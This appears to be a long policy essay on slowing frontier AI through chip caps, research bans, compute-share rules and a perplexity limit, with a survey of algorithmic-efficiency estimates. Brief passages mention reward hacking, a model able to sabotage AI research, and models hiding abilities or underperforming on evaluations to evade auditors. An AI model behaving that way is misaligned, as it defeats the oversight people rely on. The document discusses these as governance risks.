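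A cap on the stock of chips can also keep delaying developers after the law behind it ends. If a government repeals a limit on training runs, labs that have been accumulating chips can start much larger runs the next day. If the law had capped the chips themselves, the labs would have to wait for more to be made. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed destroying chip factories and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and guessed that the race would then take 10 to 20 years to resume. Another pointed to China's effort to build such a machine, which by that account began around 2019, produced a prototype in 2025 and aims to produce working chips by 2028. That is close to a decade, even for a well-funded state that could hire experienced engineers and buy some of the parts.

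The value of a slowdown depends on how people use the extra years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments run badly, can leave the world worse off, with political will used up and safety research done on systems too weak to reveal much about later ones. Its author still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none. The author guesses that the chance of a "great future" is 20 percent without a slowdown, 50 percent with ten years of harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 95 percent with ten years of the full plan, in which governments also steer the research itself.

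## The case for limiting research or capability as well

A cap on compute leaves developers free to look for better methods, and many people who want to slow AI down think that search must be restrained too. Larsen and Dean point out that any plan that slows development has to reduce one of its inputs, such as training, experiments or labour, or make developers use those inputs less efficiently. Most proposals target an input, but OpenAI's chief scientist would limit the model itself.

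### Banning the research

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would hold AI near its present level, possibly for decades. Coalition governments would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, power consumption and inspections, and track new chips from the factory. They would move nearly all of these chips to monitored sites. Companies could keep running their existing models.

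The coalition could change the limits on training runs (10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed above 10²²) and on unmonitored clusters (16 H100s), which are examples. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The drafters want few parties to have a say in amendments so that the council can act quickly. The restrictions would end once the danger had passed. One sign of that might be a research field with a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend).

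Scher and colleagues think a ban on research is necessary even if the council can lower the limits, because lowering them soon becomes impractical. If efficiency triples every year, as they assume, the allowance for unmonitored clusters would have to shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than a single chip after three. They conclude that any inspection system that is not draconian would last only a few years at this rate.

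A sudden advance might not give governments the warning that steady progress would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. Another such invention would make 16 chips as useful as 115 were the day before. They also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning might need so little compute that no limit on FLOP would catch them.

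The treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances frontier AI and research that makes inspection harder, presumably including ways to train one model across many small, scattered clusters. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would stay legal. Scher and colleagues think governments can police the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They would also check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

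The drafters admit they are "not excited about the prospect of restricting research", but they describe the ban as necessary in practice to stop superintelligence. They expect it to be fairly broad within AI but hope it will do negligible damage outside the field.

A limit on research would be hardest to enforce for small experiments. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and a 16-chip cluster could complete one in under three weeks. A researcher could develop a new method entirely in such runs, and inspectors might not learn of it until somebody disclosed it or used it at a larger scale. How much this matters depends on whether methods that work in small runs also work in large ones.

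AI systems that do research pose a bigger difficulty. Inspectors can interview a few thousand specialists, but a model running legally in a monitored data centre can also write code and propose algorithms. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments must act before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development, because such a system could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for missing hardware. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive inspection. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. Writing code is only part of research, so developers may not have trained such a system yet, but a treaty signed today would probably need some controls on running models, which its drafters hoped to avoid.

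The ban must also cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The coalition they propose would start with sanctions and visa bans against a country that refused to comply, and might then disrupt its AI projects.

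### More chips, slower methods

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends almost the opposite approach to hardware. Under its Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The stock of chips keeps growing under a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell permits to add computing capacity. Governments slow AI mainly by holding back progress in algorithms.

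The AI Futures Project prefers this arrangement because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre, so each new legal data centre widens the open companies' lead. In the comments on its *Plan A*, a list of research questions posted the day after the scenario, a reader worried that a secret project might have enough chips to build superintelligence. The reply was that the plan deliberately scales up compute because algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not.

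That is a problem for Plan A because it also requires companies to publish everything. One of the scenario's authors has estimated that publishing training code would leak several times as much progress as strict secrecy would. But publishing also lets governments see what everyone is working on and enforce the rules. Since Plan A doesn't keep methods secret, it needs governments to stop people from discovering the most useful ones.

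Tom Davidson, who has written about how AI might accelerate its own development, objects that the plan adds "dry tinder". Most of the new chips would be used for work other than capability research, such as serving customers. If the deal collapsed, their owners could quickly switch them to that research, and developers would resume the race with far more hardware than they had when it stopped.

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion take six times as long, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Suppose the deal fails and an intelligence explosion would take three years on a small stock of chips. On a stock ten times larger, it would take about six months (four and a half to ten months across the interval), leaving people less time to notice that something was going wrong and stop it.

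The treaty draft has a milder form of this weakness. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that left the treaty could move fast while AI chips still exist, but might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure if every country had dismantled its own. They keep the chips anyway, because people get a lot of value from running existing models. Plan A goes further and lets the number of chips grow. It also has governments accept what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. The threat of losing its own data centres might deter a government from breaking the deal, but it would help less if both sides decided to resume the race.

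In response to Davidson's objection, the AI Futures Project suggests a variant that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, which it thinks would be easier to enforce. A smaller legal stock of chips would leave less compute to fuel rapid AI progress if the deal collapsed, but it would also give the open companies a smaller lead over any secret project. Which version is safer depends on whether the deal is more likely to collapse than a secret project is to succeed. The AI Futures Project has asked for more research on both risks, including how often international agreements break down.

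Nobody knows how well governments could slow algorithmic progress, either. They might forbid experiments that need huge amounts of compute, but the AI Futures Project lists the effect of such a rule on software progress as an open question. If the effect turns out to be small, it says, governments may need a different measure, such as a limit on total compute, which would turn Plan A into an input cap.

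### Rationing compute for research

Governments could slow research by limiting the compute that companies spend on it, without forbidding any particular idea. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes such a rule for American companies. Each would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including private work on capability.

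Companies would have an incentive to relabel capability research as safety research, so Lifland and colleagues would require them to publish, with few exceptions, all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that hid capability work there would have to reveal it to its competitors.

The 15 percent limit that Larsen and Dean proposed in November applies directly to capability work. In their example, an unrestrained company spends 66 percent on capability work, including the customer conversations it later uses for training, and 4 percent on research with little effect on capability.

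A simple calculation comes close to their rough estimate of a year's delay. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts the compute for capability work by a factor of 4.4. Suppose the company's total compute grows 3.75-fold a year, as it would if it kept pace with the growth in hardware efficiency and investment that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The company then makes up the cut in

**ln 4.4 / ln 3.75 ≈ 1.1 years**

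The compute used for capability returns to its pre-limit level after 13 months, and from then on stays about 13 months behind where it would have been. The August minimums, which leave 5 percent of compute for capability, would put it almost two years behind. Limiting the share therefore causes a roughly fixed delay, because total compute can still grow. To get a longer delay, governments would have to keep lowering the share or cap the total as well. Lifland and colleagues propose that governments measure what frontier models can do and adjust the minimums accordingly, which would also let them respond to gains in efficiency.

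The calculation assumes that everyone reports honestly. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capability work. An outside auditor would check the results. Larsen and Dean think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent might really be using 21 percent, and the delay in the example would fall from 13 months to about ten. Larsen and Dean are especially worried about misclassified work and compute outside the company's own books.

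Deciding what counts as capability work is difficult even for an honest company, because safety research often improves models too. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that counting everything an AI company does would be a simple and robust definition. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still do safety research and serve customers, but they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that advances capabilities.

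They also treat small computing jobs as negligible. This seems reasonable for most of what a lab does today, since such jobs cannot take up much of the allowance. But if much of AI progress came from good ideas and experiments that use little compute, a company could stay well within its 15 percent and keep improving its AI. The limit would then restrain capability much less than the 13-month calculation implies.

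Lifland and colleagues propose another option that limits the use of AI for AI research more directly. Companies could use a model for this work only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. A stronger model could then not start work on its successor straight away. The delay would also apply to any model capable of sabotaging that research, so its first opportunity would come later. Auditors would have to tell AI research from ordinary programming, though, and a company under pressure would have a strong incentive to blur the difference.

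Companies can start accounting for their compute use before a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to check its figures. Such disclosures do not slow AI development, but no one could enforce a limit on research compute without them. A limit of this kind also leaves the potential for a rapid acceleration, since a company that abandons it can move its chips back to capability research.

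### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that does not mention compute or research. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity* and use it to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

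**loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)**

**perplexity = e^loss**

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually work with the loss, also called log-perplexity, and they measure it after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI measures its models on a sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. The table gives the values from Pachocki's essay, as reported in Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The middle columns convert these values, assuming natural logarithms.

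| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Unknown abilities that change the field |

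The differences look small, but Pachocki says that solutions to old mathematical problems appeared one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss near 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone, and would then move to the next limit.

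Rising efficiency does not loosen a limit like this. In a simplified scaling law, the loss L depends on training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

**L = L₀ + k × (A × C)^(−α)**

L₀ is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is never perfectly predictable, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to data. If the law caps C, the loss keeps falling as A rises, whereas a legal minimum for L caps the product A × C, which is effective compute. Under the second rule, when methods become three times as efficient, the largest legal training run shrinks to a third of its size without any change to the rule. A METR employee, quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

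A perplexity limit therefore avoids the first of Barnett's two failures, in which a dangerous model becomes legal, but not the second, in which a cluster too small to monitor is enough to train one.

The limit would matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

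It is also hard to tell how much effective compute a given step on the scale represents, because nobody knows the floor, L₀. Suppose α is 0.15. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 then takes about 3.4 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.40, but about 23 times as much if it is 0.60. Near the floor, a limit that looks only slightly looser could permit a far more capable model.

### What perplexity misses

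After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward a model for outputs that score well, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

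A limit on loss can miss gains in capability. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan gives GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Similarly, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If governments had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023, OpenAI could have built almost everything it released up to late 2025 without breaking it.

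Pretraining has mattered more since then, so a limit would constrain OpenAI today in a way it would not have in 2024. But labs would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to share the worry is reward hacking, in which models trained to earn rewards sometimes do so in ways their designers did not intend. Scher and colleagues list reward hacking among the signs that developers do not yet control what they build, and note that reasoning models are especially prone to it.

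Larsen and colleagues also think the limit is incomplete, but they still support it. They think labs may already have pretrained models good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that this system could then probably build smarter successors despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add further limits. Kaplan's warning is harder to answer this way, because a limit that shifts effort to a riskier kind of training could do harm before other limits are added.

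A developer could also cheat on the measurement by making its model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z but could still be extremely capable. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle with a company that changes how it splits text into tokens or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden.

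Each lab tests on its own private code, so the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable. This seems to be the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily build a shared test set. Somebody would also have to rule on disputes, but Pachocki does not name anyone for this role in his essay.

Regulators could instead test the finished model. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index that combines many benchmarks, some of them private so that companies cannot train for them. That would capture gains from reinforcement learning. But Pachocki prefers perplexity because models soon reach top scores on tests for particular tasks, whereas OpenAI has used measurements like perplexity for years. A regulator who relied on benchmarks would need a steady supply of harder ones, and a company could deliberately underperform on them.

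OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since described a broader goal of limiting how far AI may surpass people and loosening those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer to limit risk itself, with outside assessors enforcing a maximum such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Unlike a cap on compute, such a rule would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. But nobody knows how to measure this risk, and a company that used its full allowance every month would run a risk of about 11 percent in a year.

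A limit on perplexity also would not stop research into better pretraining methods. Labs would still have reason to pursue it, if only to reach the permitted loss at lower cost, and they would accumulate discoveries they were not yet allowed to use fully. If the limit lapsed, or one company broke it, those discoveries could quickly bring capability back towards its old trend. Spies could also steal them and pass them to developers outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still expect the limit to be worthwhile because it would gain time, but they would support it much more strongly if it came with restrictions on research into pretraining algorithms.

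## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

How long a cap lasts depends heavily on how quickly methods improve. In the 16-chip cluster example, the wait is almost ten years if the compute needed falls 1.9-fold a year, and 18 months if it falls 60-fold a year. Analysts have published estimates across that whole range of rates, and some slightly below 1.9-fold.

They give the rate either as a yearly factor *g* or as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half:

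**halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g**

| Compute needed falls each year by | Halving time | Time for a 20-fold fall | Total fall in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18 months | 6.4 years | 10-fold |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.7 years | 240-fold |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.7 years | 7,800-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 100,000-fold |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 9 months | 780-million-fold |

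The last column gives good reason to doubt that the highest rates hold as long-run averages. Anson Ho, who helped produce several of the estimates, raised the problem in an Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

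### Drawing a line or fitting an equation

The more direct method is to pick a benchmark score and consider only the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. A researcher plots those models' training compute against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope is the rate at which the compute needed for that score falls.

Hernandez and Brown made fixed-performance comparisons of this kind for image recognition in 2020. According to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this rate could change about tenfold depending on the score chosen as the target. An easy target makes progress look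 slow, because older designs soon reach it through ordinary growth in compute.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, drew such lines for language models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher, who is also the first author of the treaty draft, took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given score fell between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted towards the scores with more data was about 60-fold. The 30,000-fold figure is unreliable because it comes from six models released within seven months. After weighing other studies, Scher's guess is 20-fold a year.

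Researchers can instead fit an equation relating performance, compute and time to data from many models at once. Ho and other researchers did this in a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The widely used figure of threefold a year comes from this study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold.

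*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also co-wrote, uses a simpler equation. The paper combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumes

**C = k × ln F + b**

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of using more of it, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, whose developers had used the same methods for each. They found an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

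**e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6**

The result is very sensitive to k. Estimates of k from Meta's Llama 2 models imply that the compute needed falls 4-fold a year, while those from Llama 3.1 imply 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and with only three families and 12 models, they had too little data to average it out.

### Running costs and speed contests

Two other sources of evidence avoid some of these problems. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models instead of training them. Between April 2024 and late 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at models with downloadable weights, which any company can host and which should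 therefore sell near cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, the price still fell about threefold a year.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), measured training efficiency using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same text and eight H100s. Contestants document every record, so Gundlach could estimate the FLOP each one used. Efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019, when GPT-2 appeared, to 2026. Better training data, which the contest rules out, would raise this to about 2.2-fold a year.

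The speedrun is the cleanest measurement available because the model, the data and the target stay almost the same. But the model has only 124 million parameters, so some of the winning techniques probably work only at that size, and methods that help only in large runs don't show up.

The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines older ones and puts the fall in compute at about 2.5-fold a year. It gives half the weight to the running-cost figure and splits the rest among three training studies. One of those studies adds almost nothing because it counts only gains that are the same at every scale. Without it, the same weights would give about threefold. Ho's guess from February 2026 is much higher, at tenfold, because it tries to include post-training improvements, which most of the studies largely miss.

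| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Varies about tenfold with the target |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Training compute for a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho and others (2024) | Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%); 1.5 to 64 with later data |
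| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Inference compute for a fixed science score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across three model families) |
| Scher (2025) | Least training compute for a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (mean) | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
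| Ho, for Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement covering all training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Gundlach (2026) | Training compute at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | None given |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Pool of four estimates, half of it inference | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |

Every numerical interval in the table includes a rate of threefold a year, but this is weaker support for that rate than it seems because several intervals are wide enough to include almost any other plausible rate.

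### Catching up is easier than leading

Much of the gap between 3-fold and 60-fold comes from analysts measuring different things. Scher measured *catch-up*, the fall in compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Others want to know how much newer methods improve the best model that anyone can train with a given amount of compute. This is harder to observe because nobody trained a huge model with 2012 methods, which a proper measurement would require.

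The first model to reach a score may be unusually wasteful with compute. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of Scher's score levels, in February 2025, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with what Epoch AI estimates was far less compute. Scher acknowledges that the field did not make a tenfold advance in that week. A critic argued in the comments that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both known for heavy use of compute, were driving the results. When Scher removed them, the mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not driving the results, but still did not accept that the method was reliable. The two disagreed less than it first seemed, since Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year and the critic expected about 13-fold.

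Distillation also helps developers catch up faster, sometimes much faster. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, using about 3 percent of BERT's training compute.

When a student model is distilled from a teacher, analysts usually count only the student's training compute. Suppose the teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an equally capable student takes 3 × 10²³. A chart of the least compute used to reach that capability would show a 33-fold drop. But a developer who starts with neither model needs 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce the student, 3% more than the teacher alone took.

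It is unclear how much of the measured progress comes from distillation. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks it explains most of the threefold yearly fall in running costs, as small models learn from ever better large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and they suggest heavier use of distillation at the top as one possible reason. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate and still finds a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. According to Scher, including those models hardly changes the results. This evidence is not decisive, because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model.

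### Better data and better test scores

Training data has improved too. Companies filter web text more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use other models to generate practice problems. Ho thinks most software progress may come from data rather than algorithms.

OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model and presents the split as a guess, divides the 600 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering that uses the chips better, and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed. By that estimate, they reduced it 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to what Gundlach found.

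A developer under a cap can still filter text and hire experts, so the gains from those methods should last. Gains from text written by a larger model may not last, because training on that text is a form of distillation and so depends on the larger model.

Better data can also make a model look more capable than it is. Karpathy replaced GPT-2's training text with educational web pages, which Gundlach suspects simply resemble the test questions more closely. Developers can also tune newer models to popular benchmarks that did not exist when older models were built. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly to account for these effects, because models carry much of their ability over to new tasks.

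Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Scher checked the 60-fold figure against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outscored it. That is a fall of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes far more before it answers and costs more to run, so part of the gain in training efficiency comes from moving computing work from training to use. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because even a long answer is cheap for someone intent on harm. It matters more for a lab that wants to run thousands of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips.

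Some industry estimates may also count the same gain twice. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that his estimate includes engineering that only keeps up with growing hardware. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60 to 40 percent, and then restores it to 60, its engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold speedup, but the only overall gain comes from the extra chips.

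### Whitfill's objection

A more basic criticism applies to nearly every estimate that relies on existing models. The 2024 study assumed that in any given year all labs have equally good methods. They don't, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what follows. In a simplified version of the study's model,

**ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t**

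L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and t is the date. β measures how strongly extra data lowers the loss, and β_year measures the improvement that comes with time alone. Data efficiency improves at a yearly rate of β_year / β.

Labs have some idea of how good their methods are when they choose D. A lab with excellent methods may collect less data because it is already ahead. This makes data look less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and the ratio is too high. The opposite happens if the labs with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

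Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated the rate. Experiments that held methods fixed put β at about 0.37, compared with the study's estimate of about 0.04. If selection caused the whole difference, the study overstated the rate roughly ninefold. Taken literally and applied to overall efficiency, that correction would reduce the gain from threefold a year to about 1.13-fold, a halving time of almost six years.

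Whitfill stresses that this is only a first pass, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons, and the speedrun makes such a low rate hard to believe. Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The comparison within model families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem, but it relies on very few models. Whitfill would prefer experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms.

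### Which rate applies to which cap

If a cap binds every developer, analysts should exclude efficiency gains that come from distilling larger models, because nobody may train those larger models. Labs could still distil models that predate the cap, but this mainly spreads existing abilities. They could also train a model on its own longest and best reasoning so that it reaches the same answers faster, which requires no larger model.

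The relevant estimates of the yearly fall in compute are then 1.6-fold from the speedrun, or 2.2-fold with better data, threefold for pretraining, and sixfold when distilled models are left out. The lower estimates miss post-training, and benchmark tuning may inflate the highest. Together, they suggest a rate between twofold and sixfold a year. At those rates, the cap in the example of a dangerous model that needs 20 times the legal limit would hold for between 1.7 and 4.3 years. The fall may slow once training runs stop growing.

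If a cap covers only some developers, the catch-up rate is the relevant one, because the capped developers can learn from the larger models that others keep training. Scher's 16-fold and Ho's tenfold estimates are better guides in this case, though neither is firm. The best open-weight model for cyber tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, currently matches what the leading closed models could do six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That lag also reflects the growing supply of chips available to developers who are catching up, so it doesn't directly measure efficiency gains.

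For small unmonitored clusters under a global ban, how fast the compute requirement falls depends on whether a model with the dangerous ability already exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model trained at that scale already has the ability and remains available, a small group could train its own model on the outputs, and the requirement might fall tenfold a year or faster. Otherwise, the group has no such outputs to train on, and the slower rate applies. A table that projects a 60-fold annual fall for abilities no model yet has is therefore too pessimistic about the cap.

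Under a cap on chips or energy, inference efficiency matters as well as training efficiency. The best estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, is that inference efficiency triples each year, but their data cover only about a year and a half. Tadepalli attributes 45 percent of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining software acceleration to this rate.

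## Do efficiency gains continue when compute is held down?

The estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls two- to sixfold a year mostly cover years when the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. If much of the measured progress depended on scale, part of it came from that growth in compute and would stop if the growth stopped.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes shows how easily the effect of larger training runs can be mistaken for better methods. Suppose developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and never improve their methods again. Suppose also that its advantage over the previous design is ten times larger at the scale of 2025's training runs than at the scale of 2018's. An analyst who compares each year's models with the old design will record a tenfold gain in efficiency over those seven years, even though methods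 did not change after 2018.

### What small experiments can account for

The 2024 study by Ho and others implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose first author also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, examines which inventions could account for that figure.

Gundlach and his co-authors started with *ablations*, experiments in which they swapped one component of a model for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the activation function, the way the model tracks word order, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). Most of these changes had a compute-equivalent gain of less than two, and common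 learning-rate schedules barely differed.

The gains also overlapped, so a small modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind of network it replaced, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for three things the experiments left out (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a design called mixture of experts) raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

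### An advantage that grows with the training run

The paper's explanation is that a few inventions are worth far more in large runs than in small ones. The older network was the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. The researchers trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the curve

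**L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)**

L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the assumed floor. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder and the transformer's compute rose roughly 30-fold. The curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. Later refinements to the transformer had no such effect. When the researchers restored early versions of four of its components, α hardly changed.

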